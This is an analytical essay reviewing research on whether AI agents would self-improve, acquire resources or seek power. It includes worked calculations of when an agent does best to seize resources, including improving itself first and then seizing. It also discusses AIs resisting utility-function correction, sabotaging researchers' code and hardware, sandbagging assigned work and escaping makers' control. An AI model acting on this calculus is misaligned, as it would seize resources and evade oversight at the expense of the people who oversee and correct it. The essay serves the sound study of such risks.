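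Whether trade replaces self-improvement depends largely on what an AI can buy. If developers share or license their algorithms, an AI can buy both software and hardware, and Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely in that case. If the leading projects keep their progress secret, each AI has to develop its own algorithms, and the leader might gain a large advantage over its nearest rival.

### When resources make intelligence more valuable

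In Hoffman's formula, a 1% improvement in software helps by the same percentage however much hardware the AI has. Intelligence and resources can instead replace each other, as when a better route saves fuel, or depend on each other, as when a brilliant engineer can't build anything without materials. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, allow for all these cases by separating intelligence from the physical capabilities that affect the world. They point out that AI can grow at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour cannot.

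They use a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on intelligence *I* and physical capability *P*, output is

*Y* = (½*I*^ρ + ½*P*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. The table shows output when physical capability stays at 1 and only intelligence grows.

| Intelligence | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
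|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

When σ is 0.5, output cannot rise above 2 however intelligent the agent becomes, because the agent runs short of ways to act. When σ is 2, intelligence can substitute for much of the agent's physical capability, and output keeps rising without limit as intelligence increases.

The value of σ also determines whether resources make a later step in intelligence more or less attractive. Whether a step is worth its time depends on the percentage by which it raises output. More physical capability increases the percentage gain from intelligence if σ is below one, reduces it if σ is above one, and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly one, as in Hoffman's model and the basic example.

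Suppose an agent with σ = 0.5 has an intelligence of 10 and a physical capability of 1, and can double either in five days. Doubling its intelligence would raise output by 4.8%, which is worthwhile if more than 110 days remain. Doubling its physical capability would raise output by 83%, which is worthwhile if more than 11 days remain. With 100 days left, the agent should double its physical capability and not its intelligence. After that, doubling its intelligence would raise output by 9.1%, which is worthwhile if more than 60 days remain. The agent would have 95 days left, so it should then double its intelligence too.

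The right value of σ varies by field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to research, where the effect of better AI depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. An AI that has to wait for experiments or patients has more reason to acquire laboratories or persuade people to work with it.

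### A theorem about taking resources

Some writers claim more generally that almost any agent will acquire whatever resources it can, by trade or otherwise. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of this claim in a mathematical model.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every moment the agent chooses one action in each region, and the actions available there depend on the resources it allocates to that region. Resources can be energy, matter or technology. Actions may use them up, preserve them or produce more. The agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

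An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all possible states of that region equally. Anything it does there serves only its goals elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term *cheap lunch* for a plan in one region that preserves all the resources it uses and produces new ones. A *free lunch* produces resources without needing any to begin with.

They prove three theorems:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there does not interfere with one of its best plans elsewhere, then at least one best plan produces resources in that region.
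- If those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan produces resources in that region.
- The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose there.

Suppose an agent values only what its factory produces, and it can collect energy in a desert it doesn't care about. If more energy would let the factory produce more, the agent will collect it. If the agent also values an untouched desert at five units, it will still collect the energy when the extra production is worth more than five units.

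In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to change, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it is indifferent to. If it does care about that region, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0.

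#### What the theorem leaves out

We can learn little from the theorems about the choice between intelligence and resources, because the model removes most of the opportunity cost. The agent acts in all regions at once, so collecting energy in the desert never delays work at the factory. It values only the final state, and in the Bit Universe it can lengthen a plan without penalty. The definition of a cheap lunch also requires every action to preserve the resources it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example, but a real panel takes time to return the energy used to make it, so an agent with a near deadline might not build one.

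Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent with no preferences about humans would not leave Earth alone merely because it could find more energy elsewhere. It would need a reason to think Earth's resources were not worth taking, and each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their conclusion follows in their model, where the agent can exploit every region at once. An agent that could manage only one project at a time might start with a richer region, but with a long enough time horizon it would still have reason to exploit Earth later.

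The model assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, as do the standard equations for an ideal agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can represent intelligence enhancement only crudely. For example, an agent might be able to act only once every hundred turns until it acquired certain resources, and more often afterwards. Computing power is then one more resource to collect. Agents with limited reasoning may have an incentive to become more rational, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares left such agents to later work.

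### Intelligence as a form of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) removes the special assumptions about regions and resources. It defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. Money, information and cognitive enhancement all increase that ability, so on this definition an agent that makes itself more intelligent is already seeking power.

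Tarsney represents an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent that can only flip a coin between two outcomes has one lottery, while an agent that can also choose either outcome directly has more. He asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals except that it had some. He models this ignorance by generating the agent's utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of preferences and almost never makes all outcomes equally valuable.

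He compares four ways in which position A could give an agent more power than position B:

| Relation | What position A offers | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in B and at least one more | More often than B |
| Interiority | Every lottery in B, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost always |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping the labels of some outcomes | At least as often as B |
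| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping the labels of some outcomes | More often than B |

Free information fits this scheme well because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done without it, so the information never removes a lottery. Tarsney also applies this to cognitive improvements that help an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. He connects the point to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

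A self-modification that takes five days gives the agent some new possibilities but rules out others, such as having a result by tomorrow. Tarsney admits that most if not all real choices involve such trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's options. He also shows that an agent may give something up or take a small risk to reach a more powerful position, but how much it will give up or risk depends on its goals.

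His last result is that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally prefers the first position, where its chance of an outcome it likes is 100% rather than 80%. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 60% rather than 50%. Predicting which position more agents would choose therefore requires knowing how common each kind of goal is.

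A reserve of money might protect an agent against its worst outcomes, while better reasoning might help it find a rare excellent one. Tarsney's framework counts both as power but does not rank them. So an argument that agents will seek power does not show that they will choose self-improvement, even if self-improvement is a way of gaining power.

Tarsney finds power more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent's goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values, the general thesis may be of little help in predicting what the agent will do.

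### When seeking power is worth the risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to weigh those risks in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He focuses on an AI that might try to take over the world, but he writes that the same analysis covers milder behaviour, including attempts to resist shutdown and to self-improve.

To seek power, the AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must think of the power-seeking plan. It must also care about some result in the world over a long enough period for the plan to succeed and the power to be useful. A takeover doesn't help someone who wants coffee within five minutes if it takes longer than that. A later essay by Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for more processing power might help, but the AI may not have time.

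If the AI meets these conditions, it compares its best plan for seeking power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how good the alternative is, how much the AI values success, how likely success is, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Even if she does, she will have to lie, steal, leave her present life and live under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on all of this and on how much she likes her job, so we can conclude very little from the fact that money is useful to her. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what an agent will pursue applies here too.

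The basic example can include the same considerations. Suppose an agent with 100 days left could spend ten days trying to seize resources that would triple its output. If it succeeds, it produces 270 units. If it fails, its operators shut it down and it produces nothing. The table adds one consideration at a time and shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Consideration | Chance of success needed |
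|---|---|
| The alternative is 100 days of direct work | 37% |
| The agent also dislikes the methods as much as losing 50 units | 45% |
| The alternative now includes nine self-improvement steps, for 129.7 units | 59% |
| Failure also destroys 50 units of earlier work | 67% |

Access to permitted self-improvement makes the agent less willing to seize resources in this example, because it has a better alternative. But self-improvement could also make a seizure more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 50% now and would rise to 80% after three steps of self-improvement, which take 15 days. At 50%, the agent does better not to make the attempt. After the three steps, the attempt is worth about 190 units on average, compared with 129.7 from continuing to improve and then working. The agent therefore does best by improving itself first and then seizing the resources. A designer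 who sees it choose self-improvement on the first day should not conclude that it has no use for power.

Carlsmith argues that many well-known arguments that an AI would try to take over assume it is so capable that it can succeed easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can look for a method it doesn't object to. Even a very modest goal may then be enough to motivate takeover, as with Bostrom's AI that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. When takeover is harder, what the AI could have without attempting it matters more. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants a single paperclip and a week with their family would not leave home for a month-long campaign to become slightly more certain of getting the paperclip.

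### Taking over before self-improving

*Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a LessWrong post by KvmanThinking (2025), argues that an AI that changes its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, risks changing its goals as well. To avoid that risk, it would have to understand its own values extremely well. KvmanThinking reasoned that an AI intelligent enough to do this would already be intelligent enough to take over the world, and so would not need the improvement. Many accounts put these steps in the opposite order, with the AI improving itself until it is powerful enough to take over.

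The post offers no evidence about how hard the two tasks are, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Preserving values is a difficult technical problem, but an AI that wanted to take over would have to overcome people, institutions and physical obstacles, and that requires different abilities. The argument is also weaker for small steps. An agent that rents a faster computer or speeds up one calculation may be able to leave its goals untouched, which gives a cautious agent another reason to start by buying resources instead of rewriting itself.

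The people who replied to the post mostly accepted that an AI might take over first, but this did not reassure them. One made much the same point as a commenter in 2011, that an AI might threaten human survival without improving itself. This is also the main limit of the sceptical proposal as an argument about safety. An agent that rejects a self-improvement step because seeking power is a better use of its time is no safer, because it has decided to seek power and may already be intelligent enough to do serious harm.

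A preference for trade does not make an agent safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent with no preferences about people will trade only as long as trade brings it more than force would. They are replying to Hall, who suggested that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and to others who made similar arguments about cooperation. An AI accountant, for example, might be a reliable business partner while it depends on its clients, but it would have less reason to be honest as it became able to take what it wanted.

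Another commenter replied to KvmanThinking that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals, the remaining one can still build it. That AI might not care about the successor's goals, or might wrongly believe that it had preserved its own. KvmanThinking objected that any AI with goals would care whether its successor pursued them. The commenter responded by pointing to existing AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to complete a task. If someone asks such an agent to speed up a piece of code, it will usually test the code and make it faster, but it is very unlikely to check whether the code will help train a rival AI with different goals.

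A further answer was that the AI may not get to decide. Once AI systems can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and developers already use earlier versions of their models to help create later ones. An AI that would rather earn money or gain influence could still end up working on its successor because its owners had assigned it the job. Its own view of whether the improvement was worthwhile would then matter only if it could refuse the work or do it badly on purpose.

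## The risk that the improved system has different goals

A self-improvement step can take little time and raise output as expected but still be a mistake, because the successor may have different goals from the original agent. If the successor's goals are entirely different, its extra ability is worth nothing to that agent.

Goal drift adds one number to the earlier calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a step causes drift, and suppose that a drifted successor produces nothing the agent values. The step then pays when

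(1 − *p*)(*R* − *c*)(1 + *g*) > *R*.

In the basic example, the agent produces 100 units by direct work and 104.5 with one step, so the step is worth taking only if *p* is below about 4.3%. If a drifted successor still did half its work for the old goal, the agent could accept a risk of up to 8.6%. If the successor instead did 50 units of damage, the limit would fall to 2.9%.

### The problem an AI inherits from its makers

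The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks the risk is high enough to stop most AIs that could improve themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from three premises that people use to explain why advanced AI might endanger humanity:

- Any level of ability can go with any goal.
- Instrumental convergence gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, even at its maker's expense.
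- Alignment, the task of giving a system the goals its maker intends, is hard.

None of these depends on the maker being human, so an AI that builds a more capable successor runs the same kind of risk that people run when they build AI. Salib adds that an AI able to improve itself will usually recognise the danger, and that AIs that prefer not to improve themselves can refrain together. He concludes that self-improvement is unlikely.

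An AI might be able to copy its own goal into its successor, which would cast doubt on the premise about alignment. Salib considers an AI that developers trained to make paperclips using an objective function, a formula that scores behaviour. The AI could give its successor the same formula, but if the formula rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two would be competitors. To avoid this, they could share a single running copy of the formula, so that whatever rewards one rewards the other.

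Even an AI that shares the formula may not care about it. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training, rather than the goal its makers intended. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests that each needed a key. Its training environment always had more chests than keys, so it did well by collecting every key. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

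A paperclip-making AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. Its successor, trained to find more efficient methods, might come to value casting the metal instead. The successor is an improvement according to the formula, but to the AI that values bending, it is a powerful rival that wastes metal. To pass on its real goal, the AI would have to find it among its billions of weights (parameters), and Salib notes that nobody knows how to do this.

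He gives three reasons to expect such errors by default. First, many goals earn the same reward during training, so a system is likely to begin with one of the unintended ones. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but would struggle to do so by thinking about the number of their descendants. Third, developers discard systems they catch cheating in pursuit of the reward signal itself.

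These reasons make it likely that the two systems' goals would differ somewhat, but they don't show how much the agent would lose as a result. Salib mentions a survey in which over half of machine learning experts gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. If an agent with 100 days left saw a 10% risk of complete drift in a five-day step, the step would have to raise output by more than 17% to be worthwhile. The ordinary 10% improvement would therefore not be worth the risk, but a doubling would.

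### Improvements that may leave goals alone

An AI can also become more capable without training a new system. It might buy faster processors, add a calculator or search engine, or run more copies of itself. Salib argues that copies with goals such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would compete, and that large organisations often behave in ways their members didn't intend. He accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but thinks the AI might need to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He also thinks a very large increase in speed could change the AI's priorities, because a mind running thousands of times faster would find the physical world extremely slow and might come to prefer other kinds of work.

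But an AI that rents computers doesn't need a factory, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change its goals. Writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Salib agreed that a slightly faster processor was less of a concern. He suggested counting a change as self-improvement only if it could plausibly alter a system's goals in unplanned ways, and he expected the safer changes to bring smaller gains. Under that definition, his conclusion no longer covers the changes that an agent has least reason to fear. If a faster processor takes five days to install and adds 10% to output, the agent in the basic example should still install it.

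Some readers objected that an AI that modifies itself isn't creating a rival. petersalib replied that the difference matters little, because whether the AI rewrites its own code or builds a separate system, the result may have different goals and would then want to keep them. He granted that an AI might be able to predict that its goals were about to change and stop in time, but doubted that it could do so without understanding its own parameters.

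A backup can help if something other than the modified system decides whether to restore it. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of causing goal drift, which lowers its expected output to 94 units. If a one-day test detects nine out of ten drifted successors, and an independent program then restores the old version, the expected output rises to 101.5 units, so the agent should take the step and run the test. But the agent would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that its successor departs from the old goal in fewer than 1% of situations. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the successor will meet, and a successor that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

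A simple goal may be easier to preserve than a complicated one. An agent that wants only paperclips could check its successor's work by counting them, while an agent with something like human values would have much more to check. If so, the AIs with the crudest goals would have the least reason to hold back from improving themselves, which is the opposite of what people would want. But the example of bending and casting shows that even a simply stated goal can change in training. Simplicity would help more if the AI's goal were written in readable code, and Salib limits his claim about hidden goals to current machine learning methods.

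### Waiting until the problem is solved

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning a successor. There are six possible orders.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger comes first (two orders) | Waits until it can both improve and align a successor |
| Improvement, recognising danger, alignment | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor |
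| Alignment comes before recognising danger (three orders) | Improves itself as soon as it can, without a pause |

He expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, but few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can decide whether to improve themselves. Developers may give them no choice, so rapid progress under human direction would not refute his prediction.

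Salib thinks alignment is likely to come early only if it is easy, which makes the last row less alarming than it looks. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier than improving AI, they would probably solve it soon. His ranking is less certain for systems that improve by trial and error. He argues that deliberate improvement requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. A program that tries many changes and keeps whatever scores best doesn't need this understanding. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but excludes them from his argument, which concerns agents that improve themselves to achieve their goals.

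The AI can also work on a solution during a pause, and the pause ends once it finds one. Suppose each step in the basic example has a 5% chance of causing drift, which is high enough that the agent should take none. If it first spends five days on research that lowers the chance to 1%, it can then take seven steps and expect 109 units. If the research takes ten days, it can expect 100.1, barely more than from direct work. An agent with enough time therefore has a reason to study alignment before improving itself, and the danger doesn't mean it should never improve.

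A solution would let the AI preserve its own goals, whatever they were. People would benefit only if those goals already suited them.

### A specialist in gaining power

The economist Joshua Gans had already made a narrower version of the argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He used an economic model to examine whether an AI that wants only paperclips would take all the world's resources.

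In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has without using up any resources. If an AI is stronger than every person and can always turn more resources into paperclips, it ends up with all the resources. Gans then considers an AI that starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. This AI becomes the strongest agent if, for example, every increase in strength brings in more resources than the AI spent on it.

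Gans changes this result by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. In his definition, switching on an AI creates a *control problem* if the new AI has different interests from its maker, is stronger than its maker, and wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents hold combined.

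A specialist in gaining power meets all these conditions. It would take the paperclip-making AI's resources and use them to gain more power, so nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip-making AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off. Gans concludes that the paperclip-making AI would remain powerless and obtain resources only by voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off for its existence.

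The same AI does switch on a research specialist, which looks for better ways to turn materials into paperclips. This specialist has no power of its own, so its maker can withhold resources from it. In the basic example, switching on a research specialist could be the ordinary five-day step, while switching on a power specialist would reduce output to zero. Gans's result therefore gives the agent a reason not to seek power, but no reason to stop becoming more intelligent.

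Gans considers whether the AI could give the power specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. He answers that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would have a reason to stay switched on and keep gaining power, using resources that could have gone into paperclips. He also considers a single AI that gains power itself and keeps its original goal. Such an AI would again endanger people, and Gans says his paper can't settle whether it is possible.

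Salib calls Gans's model excellent but finds its assumptions debatable, especially that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems. That assumption is important because an agent that can speed up one of its own algorithms doesn't need to switch on a specialist. Gans also assumes that the specialist will certainly betray the agent. If a specialist took ten days to set up and tripled output when loyal, the agent would face the same odds as in the earlier example of seizing resources, and it should accept up to a 63% chance of betrayal.

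### The agents that do not refrain

As a commenter told KvmanThinking, restraint works only if almost every AI holds back, because it fails if even one goes ahead with improving itself. If 100 AIs decide independently and each has a 1% chance of going ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With 500 AIs, the chance is over 99%. But copies of the same model would probably make the same decision, so the number of different designs may matter more than the number of AIs.

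The AIs that go ahead with self-improvement are also likely to be those that underestimate the risk. But an AI that expects people to shut it down may judge the risk correctly and still accept it, because it has little to lose.

Salib comes nearest to this objection when he discusses an arms race, in which each AI improves itself because it expects the others to. Suppose the agent in the basic example faces a 5% risk of drift. It expects 100 units if it refrains and 99.3 if it takes the step. Now add a rival that will seize half the agent's output if only the rival improves. The agent should still refrain if it trusts the rival to refrain, but it should take the step if it thinks the rival is more than about 1.5% likely to improve. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which both sides do best by holding back, but only if each can rely on the other. Salib suggests that AI development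 may have this form.

Salib thinks AIs could build the necessary trust more easily than people. They might show each other their code, or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. Very few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, and a small group can coordinate more easily. But he admits that showing code works only if the other AI can understand it. An AI that can't work out its own successor's goals may not be able to work out a rival's either.

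People could still build more capable systems themselves. Salib suggests that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. An AI's opposition to self-improvement could therefore make it dangerous.

### When an agent preserves its goals

The arguments so far concern agents that can't be sure what goals their successors will have. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an ideal agent that doesn't have this uncertainty. At each moment, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow next. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy.

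Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each moment, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ for every moment of delay. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent can make any change to itself at any time and knows what the change will do. Its beliefs and utility don't depend on whether it has modified itself, so it has no built-in dislike of modification.

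Everitt and colleagues compared three ways such an agent might value its options.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future policy | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent to modification and may damage itself by accident |
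| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have then | Makes only changes that do not lower its expected utility |

In one example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic agent sets its utility to 1 for every outcome and reaches the maximum of 100, however badly it plays. The realistic agent predicts that a successor with that utility function would have no reason to win, so it does not change its utility function.

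In simplified form, the realistic agent values an action *a* together with a new policy π′ as

*Q*(*a*, π′) = E[*u* + γ*V*(π′)],

where *u* is the utility of the next moment and *V*(π′) is the value of everything the new policy will do afterwards. It calculates both with its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. This holds for the situations that actually arise. A later policy might act badly in a situation the agent will never reach.

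The theorem goes further than Hibbard's earlier result on ideal agents because it covers all of an agent's best policies, even if the agent chooses at random between options of equal value.

The theorem doesn't contradict Salib, because it assumes that the agent can foresee exactly how its successor will behave. As in other models of ideal agents, the agent has no reason to become more intelligent. The theorem does show that, to care about drift, an agent must take the effects of modification into account and judge them by its present goals.

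Preserving a goal is not always good for the people who set it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers had built it to learn their values over time, it might modify itself to stop learning.

### When the agent reasons imperfectly

A real agent makes mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent's choice to fall short of the best available by up to ε units of expected discounted utility. They proved that the expected loss from moment *t* onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as about

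min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of δ at moment *t* counts as only γ^(*t* − 1)δ when the agent makes its first choice. The agent may therefore accept a policy that will perform badly later, as long as the discounted loss is no more than ε.

With γ = 0.99, the agent can achieve at most 100 units. If ε is 1, it could lose up to 2.7 units after 100 moments, 7.5 after 200 and 20 after 300. After about 460 moments, it could lose everything. The possible loss grows faster with heavier discounting. With γ = 0.9 and an error that is again 1% of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after 44 moments.

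These figures describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues constructed an example that comes close to it, but they don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. The agent has lost no more than ε by its own discounted measure, but the decline matters to designers who care about the long term and added discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. If an agent has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting but chooses perfectly according to them, each of its successors is the best one by the same slightly wrong standard. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each moment and γ is 0.99, it can lose at most 2 units out of 100. A constant loss can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, the upper limit on its loss is 99.5 units, and the true worst case is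 at least half of that.

An agent can refuse a modification because of goal drift only if it notices the drift and gives it enough weight. In Tětek and colleagues' model, knowing that its reasoning is imperfect wouldn't necessarily make an agent more reluctant to modify itself, because it would make the same kinds of mistake when thinking about its mistakes. The Gödel machine avoids these mistakes by making only changes it can prove are useful, but it therefore rejects many useful changes that it can't prove.

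### Gradual and radical changes

If an agent can't rule out drift, it might at least prefer safer kinds of change. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes evolution from revolution. In evolution, an AI learns, gets more computing power, upgrades modules and writes new subroutines. In revolution, it changes its architecture, goal system or main method of thinking. Turchin expects revolutions to bring most of the gains and most of the danger.

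A new architecture may force the AI to write its goal in a new form. If the AI makes a mistake in doing so, the improved system won't correct it, because it will have the mistaken goal. Turchin also warns that a program may crash if it rewrites the code it is running. It is safer for the AI to change a copy of itself, but then it has to test a possible rival and decide which of the two to switch off, and either might refuse to be switched off.

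Turchin expects an AI to prefer gradual changes unless it is under threat. A young AI that wants to escape its makers' control may need large gains quickly and so accept a revolution. But a revolution also takes time to prepare and test, and an AI that is very short of time may have to do without one. He gives a simple condition under which an AI trying to take over would skip extensive self-improvement:

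*p*₁ > *p*₂ × *p*₃.

Here *p*₁ is the chance of success without self-improvement, *p*₂ the chance of success after it, and *p*₃ the chance that the AI survives the process. If self-improvement would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the AI should skip it when the process has more than a 37.5% chance of destroying it.

An AI that avoided revolutions might still improve a great deal. Turchin lists about 30 kinds of improvement and supposes that each one doubles an AI's ability. If the gains multiply, the AI would become more than a billion times as capable. The doublings are guesses, and some of the 30 improvements are revolutionary. But even ten safe doublings would make the AI about 1,000 times as capable.

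Gradual change isn't always safe for an agent's goals, however. Turchin notes that an AI may interpret the same goal differently after its picture of the world changes. A robot told to remove all spheres from a room might decide, through ordinary learning and without rewriting any code, that a human head is a sphere. But a large purchase of hardware may leave an agent's goals unchanged. Which part of the agent changes may matter more than the size of the change.

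Splitting a change into smaller steps can reduce or increase the risk of drift, depending on how the risk grows with the size of the change. Two ordinary steps of 10% raise output by 21%, and if each has a 1% chance of causing drift, the total chance is about 2%. Making both changes at once is more dangerous if the risk grows faster than the gain. If it grew with the square of the gain, for example, the risk would be over 4%. But if the risk comes from transferring the goal to new code, and every transfer is equally risky, one large change has a risk of 1%, about half that of two small ones.

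Small steps give the agent more chances to test its successors, but they also make each change harder to detect. Turchin reports that verifying a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. A 1% change in goals could be just as hard to notice. And if each successor compares the next one only with itself, the goals could drift far from the original over many steps without any single test failing.

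### How drift accumulates

The table applies the same risk of goal drift to every step in the basic example, which starts with 100 days left. The agent takes a step only if it raises expected output as measured by the original goal. A successor whose goals have drifted produces nothing of value.

| Chance of drift per step | Steps taken | Accumulated chance of drift | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
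| 0% | 9 | 0% | 129.7 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.9% | 128.5 |
| 1% | 8 | 7.7% | 118.7 |
| 2% | 7 | 13.2% | 110.0 |
| 3% | 5 | 14.1% | 103.7 |
| 4% | 2 | 7.8% | 100.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 100 |

With a 1% risk per step, the agent stops only one step earlier than it would with no risk. By then it has taken eight steps and accepted a 7.7% total chance of losing everything. It would have refused a single 10% improvement at that risk, but it accepts the risk for eight because together they more than double its daily output. Among the risks in the table, the total chance of drift is highest at 3% per step, where each step is dangerous but several are still just worth taking.

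An agent that underestimates the risk of goal drift can have a lower expected output than if it had never improved itself. If it believes the risk is 0.1% per step when it is really 3%, it takes nine steps. The chance that its goals drift along the way is then 24%, and its expected output is 98.6 units, less than the 100 it could have produced by working directly.

A longer horizon makes the agent accept far more risk. With 1,000 days left and a 1% risk of drift per step, it would take 188 steps and have an 85% chance of drifting. This would still maximise its expected output, because the few successors that kept the goal would be so productive. But if each step took twice as long as the one before, the agent would take four steps instead of five, and its total chance of drift would be 3.9%.

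## How existing self-improving systems choose their next change

Several research groups have built systems that rewrite part of their own software, test the result and repeat. Most are coding agents, which combine a language model with a *scaffold*, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. The agent edits the scaffold but not the model. These systems make a change and then measure how well the new agent performs, whereas the original Gödel machine would have to prove that a change was beneficial before making it.

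### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example starts from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it, the system repeats four operations:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, at random but with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
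3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent tries ten coding tasks and, if it passes that stage, about 50 more.
4. The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After ten offspring, its weight falls to 0.045, and the two agents are almost equally likely to be chosen.

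The system can build on a change that lowered performance, so it doesn't follow the one-step rule. It built on such a change twice in the line of descent that led to its best agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler ways of choosing on two programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from public software projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version's best agent solved on subsets of the two benchmarks.

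| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system, after 80 new agents | 50.0 | 38.0 |
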